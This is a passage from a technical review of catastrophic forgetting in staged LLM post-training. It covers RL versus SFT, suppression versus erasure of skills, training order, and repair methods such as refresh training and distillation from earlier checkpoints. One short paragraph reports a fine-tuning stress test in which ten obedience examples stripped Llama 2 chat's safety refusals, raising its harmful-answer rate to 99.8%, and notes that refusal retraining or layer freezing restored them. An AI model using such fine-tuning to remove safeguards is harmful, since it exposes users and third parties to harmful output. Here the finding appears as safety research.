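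The quality of the answers matters too. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the latest version of the model answer old prompts and mixes those answers into later SFT stages. Replaying low-scoring answers worked worse than replaying the original training data. The paper attributes the method's benefit to the answers being on-policy, but this result suggests that being on-policy is not enough by itself.

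KL divergence also predicts forgetting less well outside the experiments that produced the rule. Across Chen and colleagues' runs, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52. For Llama-3.2-1B, KL divergence was higher after GRPO on Countdown (70.6) than after SFT on its own MMLU answers (39.3), yet only the MMLU run caused any forgetting. Longer answers can accumulate more divergence, so KL divergence is a rough way to compare tasks.

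### Four reasons for expecting little forgetting, and an exception

Wang and colleagues found that later RL stages rarely lowered scores on earlier tasks. They give four reasons to expect RL to forget less than supervised fine-tuning, but they did not test the reasons separately. Two of them depend on how the developer sets up the training.

One reason is that the model generates its own training data, so an old behaviour keeps appearing in the samples as long as it earns reward. This can only protect behaviour that the current prompts call for. A mathematics stage contains no requests for stories, so the model doesn't rehearse storytelling, though it may well rehearse careful step-by-step reasoning.

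Another reason is that RL raises an expected score instead of fitting exact text, as in the three-answer example. This holds for any task with many acceptable answers.

They also argue that rewards in different domains largely agree, since accurate and concise answers score well almost everywhere. But they acknowledge that forgetting can return when a new reward sharply conflicts with an old one, particularly if the two sets of prompts are similar. Their example is a reward for concise answers following a reward for detailed, step-by-step ones.

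Finally, they deliberately kept the domains separate by using the general-to-specialised order described earlier and by removing mathematics and competitive programming from the judge-scored stage.

The exception distinguishes creative writing from general chat more usefully than the usual division into open-ended and structured tasks does. Requests for stories look nothing like competition problems, so training with a correctness reward has few chances to conflict with what the model learned about stories from a judge's scores. This fits the loss of about one point that Ding and colleagues measured on writing after training on mathematics. Chat prompts include factual questions and requests for code, where a judge may have rewarded a full explanation and a checker later rewards only the result. Chat should therefore lose more, as it did in the Cai experiment. Instruction following is exposed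 in the same way. The largest drop that Wang and colleagues report was on IFEval after the judge-scored stage, and they attribute it to overlapping prompts.

Prompt similarity doesn't explain why training on question answering lowered the writing score by 11 points in the backward transfer matrix. Question-answering prompts look no more like story requests than mathematics prompts do.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, the same team's next report, reports that some training with verifiable rewards lowers entropy and shortens the model's reasoning, which can hurt its performance in mathematics. This conflict can arise even when the tasks' prompts are not similar. For example, a reward for following formatting rules might shorten all of a model's reasoning, including the long reasoning that competition problems need.

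Some researchers reject the idea that RL resists forgetting. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) reports catastrophic forgetting under both RL and SFT on a new benchmark for models that read images, and attributes some of the earlier optimism to narrow sets of tasks. In its experiments, GRPO's drift penalty did not prevent forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. In *Mitigating Capability Degradation in LLM Self-Improvement via Representation Geometry Regularization* (2026), models trained on mathematics lost accuracy on the 2024 AIME after further training on tool use, under all four post-training methods tested.

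### Forgetting inside a single domain

RL can also forget with no change of task. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained models on one fixed set of problems and followed each test problem separately. At every checkpoint they estimated the model's success rate on the problem and compared it with the best rate so far:

attained gain = average of (best rate so far − rate at the start)

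unrecovered loss = average of (best rate so far − rate now)

The change in the ordinary test score equals the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time at the start of training, 70% at its best and 40% at the end, the attained gain is 60 points and the unrecovered loss is 30. A benchmark would show only a 30-point improvement.

The table compares standard RL with a version that replays old successes. In the logic puzzles, the solver works out who is lying. In a cryptarithm, letters stand for digits.

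| Domain and model | RL: gain | RL: loss | RL: final score | Replay: gain | Replay: loss | Replay: final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 17.2 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 13.4 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 15.1 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 19.9 |
| Coding, Qwen2.5-3B | 30.6 | 6.3 | 66.7 | 27.9 | 3.2 | 67.0 |
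| Coding, Llama-3.2-3B | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 92.6 | 5.7 | 93.4 | 92.6 | 2.4 | 96.6 |
| Cryptarithms, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6 |

Under standard RL, the three mathematics models lost between 51% and 62% of what they had gained at some point in training, and the coding models lost about 20%. Gains in mathematics are fragile by this measure, even when the model trains only on mathematics. The figures are probably somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the true rate, but that bias applies to standard RL and replay alike.

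The on-policy data that protects other skills during RL also causes some forgetting. As the model changes, so do the answers it samples and the problems it can learn from. A problem that it always solves, or never solves, produces no update. Lai and colleagues attribute RL's stability to this, since settled behaviour is left alone. But the model also stops training on problems it has mastered. This explains only part of the forgetting, because Shen and colleagues found similar forgetting when they kept the fully solved problems in the data.

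To isolate the effect of the changing data, they saved the successful answers from RL runs and trained new models on them by SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For the Llama model on coding, the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled order.

Shuffling is impossible during a live RL run because the model hasn't generated the later answers yet. Shen and colleagues instead stored correct answers as the model found them and added a small SFT term that kept those answers likely, favouring problems that the model rarely solved. This reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. Final scores also rose in seven, though only slightly in several.

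Cryptarithms were the exception on unrecovered loss. Standard RL stopped improving on them within about 150 steps, so it had almost nothing to lose. The model forgot puzzles it had solved and no longer sampled correct answers to them, so it received no signal that could bring them back. With replay, it recovered some of them and kept learning.

Replay also preserved a wider range of solvable problems. Shen and colleagues found that, with replay, Qwen3-8B solved 75.5% of mathematics problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 68.8% without it.

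The experiments covered only domains with checkable answers. The method needs a record of which answers succeeded, and a judge that ranks drafts of a story against one another doesn't show which drafts succeeded. A version for writing would need a fixed standard for a good story, and the model could then learn to repeat the few stories that met it.

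## Whether a forgotten skill is erased or only suppressed

Every loss described so far is a fall in a test score, which measures only what a model writes. Later training may have erased the skill from the weights, or it may have suppressed the skill, leaving it in the weights but unused. Both look the same on a benchmark, but a developer can restore a suppressed skill with little effort and has to teach an erased one again.

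### Probes, prompts and retraining

One way to tell erasure from suppression is to look for the skill inside the model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) define a model as having a capability if a linear probe, a simple linear formula applied to one of its layers, gives the right output, whatever the model finally writes. In one experiment they built a small transformer that counts how often one letter appears in a string, then fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the training data the second count always differed from the first by a fixed amount, so the model could keep its old counter and add a constant. They call this kind of thin addition a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original data, could make a fine-tuned model use its old capability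 again. They found similar revivals in language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model can still use it. Changing the prompt is a more direct test of whether it can. The idea behind this test comes from *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), by Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, that paper argues that fine-tuning leaves the model's capabilities in place but skews its implicit guess about which task it faces. A prompt rarely names its task, so the model has to infer it, and after a long stage of fine-tuning on one task it may infer that task too often. The nutrition model that assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!" looks like an extreme case.

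If the problem is that the model guesses the wrong task, a prompt that makes the task clearer should help. Harmon and colleagues found that code-trained models were less likely to put their answers inside programs when the prompt included a few worked examples.

Examples in the prompt do not always help, though. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a series of classification tasks and tested it on four general tasks outside the series. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the model's average score from 42.2 to 46.6 before fine-tuning, but lowered it from 37.7 to 27.0 afterward.

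Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forgetting comes mostly from activating the wrong function. They identified the ten attention heads that most affect a model's answers on a task and added up the heads' average outputs to get a vector that represents the task. Fine-tuning changed which vector a prompt activated more than it damaged the processing behind it. Erasure cannot easily explain why, on a test of counting objects, the same Llama 2 model dropped to 67% of its original score after the second task in one series, then reached 122% two tasks later. Later tasks may have taught the model some counting, but the skill returned so easily that it had probably not been erased.

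The third method is to retrain the model briefly on the skill. If this restores the skill, the earlier training erased it only partly, if at all. This conclusion requires a comparison with a model that never had the skill, since that model might also learn it quickly. The retraining data must also not contain the test answers.

### Facts that the retraining never mentioned

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that meets the second condition. The researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They pretrained a small model on biographies of 100,000 of them and fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

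Accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new stage. To test whether the facts were lost, the team retrained the model for one pass on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. This retraining could teach the model how to answer questions, but it contained no facts about the people in the test. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% when retraining started from the model at step 150, and to 96% when it started from the end of the stage, at step 62,500. The model had kept almost all of the facts but lost the ability to answer questions about them.

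The retraining was hardly brief, since half of the original data comes to about 300,000 questions. The held-out people make the result convincing anyway.

Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and trace it to the bottom layers, those nearest the input. The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage had, which suggests that they undid that stage's changes. Later steps moved the bottom layers in quite different directions. The team therefore tried freezing those layers so that training could not change them. The table compares this with other remedies.

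| Method during the new stage | Accuracy on the original people | Accuracy on the new people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Penalty for changing important weights (best setting) | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Freezing the bottom 7 of 12 layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Mixing in 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| Mixing in 50% of the old data | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing recovered about a third of the lost accuracy without any old data. Mixing in half of the old data still left accuracy well below the 96% that separate retraining reached. The retraining test covered only the old questions, so it shows that the facts survived but not that one model can easily answer both the old and new questions.

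The same team found a similar pattern in safety training. Fine-tuning Llama 2 chat on ten examples that rewarded obedience raised the share of harmful requests it answered from 0% to 99.8%. Further fine-tuning on ten refusals that the model had written before the harmful stage brought the share back to 0.8%. Freezing the bottom six layers during the harmful stage kept the share at 1.2%.

Sometimes a score falls too far for the loss of a skill alone to explain it. In an appendix, *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, fell from 84.3 to 8.8 after one pass of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics at a fairly high learning rate. Guessing would score about 50, so the model had most likely stopped giving usable answers. At a quarter of that learning rate, the score was 78.7.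 Training on code at the higher rate left BoolQ unharmed, at 85.5, and lowered three of the other four general scores by only 1 to 4 points.

### A grammar with deleted rules

Zheng and colleagues showed that a model can retain facts after it stops stating them. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how much longer the facts last and what finally destroys them. They used an artificial grammar because every rule in it is known, so they could track each one.

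The grammar builds a sequence of 16 tokens by starting with one of 24 symbols and replacing every symbol with a pair, four times in a row. At each level a symbol has six possible pairs, which work like six phrases with the same meaning. No two symbols share a pair, so every valid sequence has exactly one derivation. Each sequence takes 15 replacements, so there are 24 × 6¹⁵, or about 11 trillion, possible sequences.

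Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this grammar for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences that used only the remaining rules. The new data therefore introduced no new rules.

They followed two measurements as training went on:

- The generation probe has the model write thousands of sequences, and a program works out which rules it used. Before fine-tuning, about half of the replacements used rules that were due for deletion.
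- The representation probe takes a sequence made from kept rules and swaps one pair for a deleted pair with the same meaning. It then compares the model's internal representations of the two sequences. An overlap of 1 means that the model treats the pairs as synonyms. For a baseline, the team swapped in a symbol with a different meaning.

The model soon almost stopped using the deleted rules at every level. It suppressed the lowest-level rules first and the top-level rules last, and the time this took scaled with k^(level ÷ 2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol. With three rules kept, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues link this to the strength of the training signal, because deleting a high-level rule changes the odds of the next token less than deleting a low-level one. They can justify this argument only for the lowest level,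 and a simplified linear version of the model was too slow at higher levels.

The representations lasted far longer. Their overlap stayed near 1 for orders of magnitude more training steps before it began to fall towards the baseline. Until then, the model could still interpret the deleted rules, although it no longer generated them. When the context used deleted rules and the next token followed kept ones, it predicted that token almost as well as possible.

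### What halving the learning rate does

The two kinds of forgetting respond differently to the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates have about the same size whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight the same way, the weight moves a distance proportional to the rate times the number of steps. If the pushes are random noise, they partly cancel, and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The time needed to move a given distance is therefore

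steady push: steps = distance ÷ rate

random noise: steps = (distance ÷ rate)²

Suppose at a rate of 0.0001 a model stops using a skill after 1,000 steps and loses the representation behind it after 1,000,000. These step counts are invented, but they follow the scaling the team measured.

| Learning rate | Steps until the skill disappears from the output | Steps until the representation is lost |
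|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.00005 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |

Halving the learning rate doubles the time it takes to suppress the old skill and quadruples the time it takes to erase it. A developer who halves the rate and trains for twice as long would therefore suppress the skill just as much but get only half as far towards erasing it.

Luo and colleagues tested three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. The suppression curves lined up when time was rescaled by the rate, and the representation curves when it was rescaled by the rate squared. They also changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations decayed exactly as before. Accumulated noise, rather than continued pressure against the old knowledge, seems to erase it.

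Two common training settings change how quickly the model's internal representations of a skill disappear, but not how quickly the model stops using the skill. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, on a timescale of about 1 ÷ (learning rate × decay strength) steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. If this is shorter than the time noise would take to erase the representations, they disappear sooner. A pull towards the pretrained weights slows their loss, and a strong enough pull kept them intact for the whole run. With either setting, the model stopped writing the deleted rules just as quickly. A developer who adds a pull towards the pretrained weights may therefore preserve a skill inside the model and still see its test score collapse.

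The experiment also shows the limits of the other two methods, relearning and prompting. When Luo and colleagues retrained the model on the full grammar, relearning took longer the more fine-tuning the model had been through, even while a linear probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had pushed the probabilities of those rules lower and lower, and retraining had to undo that first. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, although the team ran this test only once. Prompting also failed to bring back the deleted rules. When given the first half of a sequence written partly in those rules, the model continued with the rules that had been kept. Quick relearning or a successful prompt is good evidence that a skill survived, but slow relearning or a failed prompt is only weak evidence that it was erased.

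### English and French

In a second experiment, on real text, Luo and colleagues pretrained a model with 34 million parameters on passages in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then trained it on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100. To test its understanding, they compared its representations of normal French sentences with those of the same sentences with the words scrambled. The two grew more alike only after step 100, a sign that the model was losing its understanding of French.

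Retraining on both languages gave similar results. French recovered almost at once when retraining started from step 100, but from step 1,000 it took nearly as long as for a model that had only ever seen English. The pattern was the same when the team removed English instead of French, and when Turkish replaced French.

The gap between suppression and erasure was much narrower here than in the grammar. By step 1,000, the model had read only about 1% as much text as in pretraining and had lost most of its advantage in relearning French. Much larger models may keep this advantage for longer. The team also trained two Qwen coding models, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on a single style of indentation or text formatting, and saw a similar gap only in some cases.

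These results also cover only later training on narrower data, whereas a mathematics stage after a writing stage brings new material. When Luo and colleagues replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the model's predictions got worse and then recovered in stages, but the team leaves a full analysis for later work. They did not study RL.

### Writing habits and mathematical procedures

The two timescales suggest one reason open-ended tasks could be fragile. A judge's opinion of a story may depend heavily on tone, length and format, which are output habits that a later training stage could change within a few hundred steps. Solving a mathematics problem may depend more on stored procedures, which would decay slowly. If so, writing scores would fall early and recover quickly, while mathematics scores would fall late and be harder to restore.

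None of the experiments discussed here tests this conjecture directly. The probing studies used grammars, invented biographies and a choice of language. No team trained a model to write, saw its writing score fall and then checked whether the skill was still there.

Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing the conjecture. They fine-tuned four chat models on a series of classification tasks and, separately, on a series of text-generation tasks. After the classification series, the models had lost at most 2.3 points on the tasks they had learned, and one had gained slightly. After the generation series, they had lost 5.6 to 7.9 points, from scores of only 25 to 28. This agrees with the first half of the conjecture, but the generation score measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference text, so a change of style would lower it even if the new answer were just as good. The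 tasks also did not include creative writing.

Zheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on eight real tasks in sequence. The table lists the first seven in training order and omits the eighth because no training followed it. The last column comes from a separate run with the bottom six layers frozen throughout.

| Task | After its own stage | Lowest later score | At the end | At the end, six layers frozen |
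|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance of Chinese posts | 56.6 | 0.0 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Tone of financial statements | 71.3 | 0.0 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| Summaries of council meetings | 74.1 | 65.0 | 70.2 | 60.2 |
| Code completion | 52.4 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| School science questions | 59.3 | 22.4 | 23.9 | 23.9 |
| Arithmetic, first set | 65.3 | 21.3 | 27.2 | 70.4 |
| Arithmetic, second set | 67.8 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 62.0 |

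The two classification tasks scored zero after the science stage, then 41.8 and 62.4 after the next stage. That stage taught arithmetic, not classification, so the classification skills must have been suppressed rather than erased. The score on the first arithmetic set fell 44 points as soon as the model trained on the second, but freezing the bottom layers prevented the drop, so it is doubtful that the model had lost its arithmetic. Summarization, the most open-ended task in the table, lost only 4 points. The comparison somewhat favors summarization, because its score gives partial credit for overlapping words, while a classification answer in the wrong format gets nothing.

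Mathematics scores also depend on output habits. In Cai and colleagues' three-stage sequence, the mathematics score fell to 0.9, probably too suddenly for slow erasure. In Ding and colleagues' sequence, returning about a tenth of the units to their earlier weights recovered more than half of the mathematics loss. The half of the conjecture that says mathematics fades slowly therefore has little support. How far a score falls may depend more on how strictly the test checks the form of an answer than on the test's subject.

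Luo and colleagues' scaling suggests a test of whether the skill is erased or suppressed that takes little compute. A team could run the mathematics stage that follows writing, then run it again from the same starting point at half the learning rate for twice as many steps. If the writing score falls by the same amount, consistent updates in one direction are suppressing the skill. If it falls by clearly less, noise in the updates is eroding the skill. The team could then briefly retrain the damaged model on letters and dialogue, test it on stories, and do the same with a model that had the same mathematics training but no writing stage. If the damaged model recovered much faster, its writing skill would have survived.

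## Choosing a training order and repairing what was lost

Developers who train in stages can limit forgetting by choosing a good order, and they can repair a damaged skill afterwards. Research teams disagree about the best order. They disagree less about the repairs, some of which take only a few dozen updates.

### From the transfer matrix to an order

Li and colleagues use the backward transfer matrix to choose a training order. For four tasks, the matrix takes four training runs. Training all 24 possible orders would take 64 stages, even if orders that start with the same sequence of tasks shared the stages for that sequence.

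To forecast 24 results from four runs, the team makes two assumptions:

- **Constant transfer.** Training on task i multiplies the score on task j by the same factor at any point in a sequence.
- **Full recovery.** Once the model has trained on all of a task's data, it scores as well on that task as a model trained on nothing else, whatever came before.

The first assumption treats forgetting as negative transfer, and the second sets rigidity to zero. The first fails in the sequences described earlier for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where question answering raised the mathematics score when it came before the mathematics stage and lowered it when it came after. The second fails for Qwen-2.5-7B, where chat ended 9.6 points short when mathematics came first. Li and colleagues call the first assumption a toy approximation but consider the second reasonable when each dataset is large enough.

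Together, the assumptions give every task a forecast:

log(final score on j) = log(score on j when trained alone) + sum of entries (i, j) over every task i trained after j

If writing is trained last, its forecast is its single-task score, 78.4. If it is trained first, that score is multiplied by a factor for each later task. The published forecasts imply factors of 0.966 for mathematics, 0.849 for question answering and 0.966 for code, which gives 78.4 × 0.966 × 0.849 × 0.966 = 62.1. Training writing first instead of last should therefore lower its score by about 16 points.

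A developer who wants the best overall result can add up these logarithms for all the tasks and choose the order with the largest total. The single-task scores are the same in every order, so only the matrix entries matter. Each pair of tasks contributes one entry, determined by which task comes first. Finding the best order is known as the linear ordering problem. It is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but a computer can check 24 orders instantly. The team's formula also lets a developer give some tasks more weight than others.

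For longer lists of tasks, Li and colleagues give a greedy rule. At each step, it adds up the effects that the unplaced tasks have on each other, column by column, and places next the task that the remaining ones would harm least. These are the sums for the matrix in the measurement section:

| Step | Code | Mathematics | Question answering | Writing | Placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.06 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −0.20 | Code |
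| 2 | | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.16 | Mathematics |
| 3 | | | +0.01 | −0.16 | Question answering |
| 4 | | | | 0 | Writing |

The rule gives the order code, mathematics, question answering, writing. Sorting the tasks once by their full column sums gives the same order. A column sum measures the harm a task receives, although the paper explains the sorting as favouring tasks that do little harm to others.

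Two entries account for almost two thirds of the difference between this order and its reverse: the harm to writing from training on question answering, and the harm to question answering from training on mathematics. If either entry were wrong, the recommendation could easily change. The first is open to doubt because it comes from 20 writing prompts and the harm does not appear on the validation set (see the measurement section).

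### How the chosen order performed

Li and colleagues also searched all 24 orders, and the greedy order came second on both the test and validation scores. On the test scores, the best order was the greedy one with its first two tasks swapped. Its forecast average gain over the starting model was 12.9%, against 12.2% for the greedy order. On the validation scores, the best order was code, writing, mathematics, question answering, with a forecast gain of 26.0% against 25.9%. These differences are negligible, but the best order on the validation scores trains writing second. The team rejected that order because of their entropy argument, so the case for training writing last did not rest on the validation matrix alone.

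They then trained a model in the greedy order and compared it with two alternatives. Joint training mixes all four datasets at random in every batch, for the same three passes over the data. Model merging trains four separate models and combines their weight changes into one.

| Task | Forecast for the greedy order | Greedy order | Joint training | Model merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 57.3 | 60.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
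| Question answering | 51.9 | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.8 |
| Code | 35.4 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 34.4 |
| Writing | 78.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 67.5 |

The forecasts for code and question answering were nearly exact, and the other two were too low. Training in stages beat joint training on every task, but the writing margin of 1.2 points is smaller than the usual 2-point spread in those scores. More than half of the 5.6-point mathematics margin comes from one small contest set, AMC23, where the staged model scored 70.0 and the jointly trained one 51.0. The average gap on the other five sets is 3.0 points.

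The team trained only four of the 24 orders, so a better one may exist. The same order also did much worse on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, where mathematics ended about nine points below its single-task score.

### Training the high-entropy task first

Cai and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They argue that tasks which keep entropy high and reasoning flexible should come early, because they leave the model freer to learn the more structured tasks that follow. That means training on chat before mathematics.

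Their overall averages support this on Qwen (42.0 against 39.7) but not on Llama (21.5 against 27.9). The averages cover 11 tests, five of which measure neither chat nor mathematics. The table splits each gap by type of test, and a positive number means that training on chat first scored higher.

| Tests | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (3) | +0.1 | +1.1 |
| Chat (3) | +0.7 | −8.5 |
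| Instruction following (2) | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge and logic (3) | +1.6 | +1.0 |
| Total | +2.3 | −6.4 |

About two thirds of the Qwen advantage comes from general tests that neither stage trained for. The gain in mathematics, which the entropy argument is meant to explain, is close to zero. On Llama, training on chat first was slightly better for mathematics and general knowledge but much worse for chat. Training on chat first therefore seems to protect the skills trained after it and some general ability, but it leaves chat exposed to forgetting.

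The earlier comparison of rigidity and forgetting helps reconcile the two recommendations. A task scores higher when trained first than when trained last only if its rigidity exceeds its forgetting, which was true for chat on Qwen but not on Llama. Li and colleagues assume zero rigidity, so their method can only move a fragile task later. Cai and colleagues give more attention to rigidity, which matters on one of their two models. A developer with two tasks can measure both quantities with four training stages, one for each task alone and one for each task after the other.

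### General skills before specialised ones

Wang and colleagues train on tasks from broadest to narrowest, starting with general human preference and ending with software engineering. Like Cai and colleagues, they put a judge-scored stage first, but they do so to stop broad training from overwriting narrow skills. The order therefore mainly protects the coding skills, which are trained last.

The preference stage also reduced verbosity and improved reasoning, which made later work easier. In the team's earlier work on mathematics and code alone, mathematics training raised coding scores, and the coding stage that followed did not lower mathematics scores.

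The pipeline succeeds partly because it repairs the damage in the stage right after it occurs. The preference stage had cut the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score to 45.5, but the next stage trained instruction following directly. The finished model scored 90.2 in the better of its two answering modes.

The team's next model reversed those two stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* explains that instruction following came first because training it can damage human preference scores, whereas preference training barely affects instruction following. This applies the greedy rule's reasoning to one pair of tasks. The report also mentions that preference training can partly trade off against instruction following, so it probably does a little harm. It concludes that the best order depends on how a particular model behaves after supervised training.

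The three recommended orders seem to protect different things. Training on structured tasks first protects writing, training on chat first protects the tasks that follow it, and training on general tasks first protects specialised skills. Each team used its own starting models and stage lengths, and no order has worked well in every setting.

### A short refresh of the damaged task

If a training order damages one task, the simplest repair is to train on that task again. After its four training stages, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's mathematics score was down to 57.66. Ding and colleagues then gave the model 135 more updates on mathematics alone, and the score rose to 66.04, recovering 95% of the loss. On the four contest sets they had not used to choose checkpoints, the score rose from 58.06 to 66.43, just below its peak of 66.48.

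They compared this refresh with two methods that use data from all four tasks. Joint training started from the original model, while replay of all domains started from the same damaged model as the refresh.

| Method | Updates | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, no repair | | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 | 64.25 |
| Mathematics refresh | 135 | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 | 66.39 |
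| Replay of all domains | 150 | 63.54 | 51.09 | 62.56 | 86.08 | 65.82 |
| Joint training | 1,035 | 64.80 | 48.61 | 62.11 | 86.97 | 65.62 |

The refresh had the best average, but by less than a point, and the team ran each method once. It finished 2.5 points above replay in mathematics, while the other three scores were almost identical. Replay used far fewer mathematics prompts, about 9,600 if the four tasks had equal shares of each batch, compared with 34,560 for the refresh, yet it recovered two thirds of the loss. A developer who does not know which skill has suffered may therefore prefer replay.

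The four stages took 1,215 updates, and the refresh brought the total to 1,350, about 30% more than joint training. The refresh is a small addition for a model that has already been through the stages, but a developer starting from scratch would use fewer updates by mixing the data from the start.

The refresh was not much shorter than the original mathematics stage. It took 135 updates and gained 8.4 points, while the original stage took 180 and gained 6.9. The model relearned mathematics just a little faster than it had first learned it, so the result is only modest evidence that the skill had survived intact. Most of the gain did come early in the refresh.

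A longer refresh can cause forgetting again. When Ding and colleagues retrained the model on code after its mathematics stage, code improved early while mathematics changed little, but mathematics fell more visibly as the code training continued. On Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a refresh of 45 updates raised mathematics from 47.56 to 48.76 and changed question answering by only 0.1 points. That model had lost so little beforehand that the result is weak evidence of how well the method repairs severe forgetting.

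The team did not test a writing refresh because writing came last, so no later training could have eroded it. The single-task writing run needed only 120 updates, so a refresh might well take little compute, but it could harm other tasks. Fine-tuning on writing alone lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points.

### Why a short refresh can be enough

Ding and colleagues explain the quick recovery with the curvature account from the section on gradients. On that account, most of the harm comes from movement in the few directions where the mathematics loss is steep. When mathematics training resumes, those directions have the strongest gradients, so training corrects the movement along them first.

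In the earlier example, the weights moved 0.1 in a steep direction (curvature 100) and 0.1 in a flat one (curvature 1). With a step size of 0.005, each update of plain gradient descent removes half of the remaining steep movement but only 0.5% of the remaining flat movement. After ten updates, 0.1% of the steep movement and 95% of the flat movement are left. The mathematics loss is almost back to its minimum, although the weights are still far from their old position. The model can therefore keep most of what it learned from the later tasks.

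According to the same theory, a few updates can do only limited harm to other tasks because they can move the weights only so far. The possible harm grows with each update, so a refresh that runs too long gains little for mathematics and risks more damage to the other tasks. The theory does not give a best length, and the team chose it by experiment.

This explanation is possible but unproven. It assumes that the mathematics loss curves upward in all the shared directions and that movement in other directions interferes little. It also assumes plain gradient descent on a fixed loss, but the real runs used an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, and the answers changed as the model did. At the end of the question-answering stage, the team measured negative curvature in the direction it had selected, which does not fit the first assumption.

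### Distillation from earlier checkpoints

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* repairs several skills at once with multi-domain on-policy distillation. The developers keep the checkpoint that did best in each domain and use these as teachers. The current model, the student, answers a prompt, and the teacher for that prompt's domain gives its own probability for every token the student wrote:

signal for a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

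If the teacher assigns a token 60% probability and the student assigns it 30%, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns it 10% and the student 40%, the signal is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. When the two agree, nothing changes. Distillation provides far more information per answer than ordinary RL, which gives one reward to a whole answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

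The developers used three teachers. The human preference teacher had trained on a preference reward, and the teacher for instruction following and science came from the RL stages just before the distillation. The mathematics teacher was the model before any RL. Some RL with verifiable rewards had shortened the model's reasoning and hurt its mathematics, and the developers repaired this by training it to imitate that earlier version.

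Training usually converged in 40 to 50 updates. On Arena-Hard, where a model judges answers to open-ended prompts, 52 updates of distillation raised the score on hard prompts from 71.5 to 85.5 and on creative writing from 40.6 to 71.0. Preference RL from the same checkpoint took 160 updates to reach 80.7 on hard prompts and 71.2 on creative writing. In a separate test on mathematics alone, distillation raised the 2025 AIME score from 89.9 to 92.0 within 30 updates, and GRPO reached 91.0 after 25.

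These update counts make distillation look somewhat more efficient than it is, because the count of 52 excludes the preference teacher's own RL run. The method also requires the developer to store several checkpoints and run a teacher over every answer. But it needs no new reward or outside model, and all the teachers share the student's vocabulary.

After distillation, the pipeline continued with preference training, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. The finished model scored 78.7 on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, higher than just after distillation. Training on code and software engineering therefore did not undo the model's writing gains, though the published scores do not show whether it removed some of the gain from preference training.

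### Averaging with an old checkpoint

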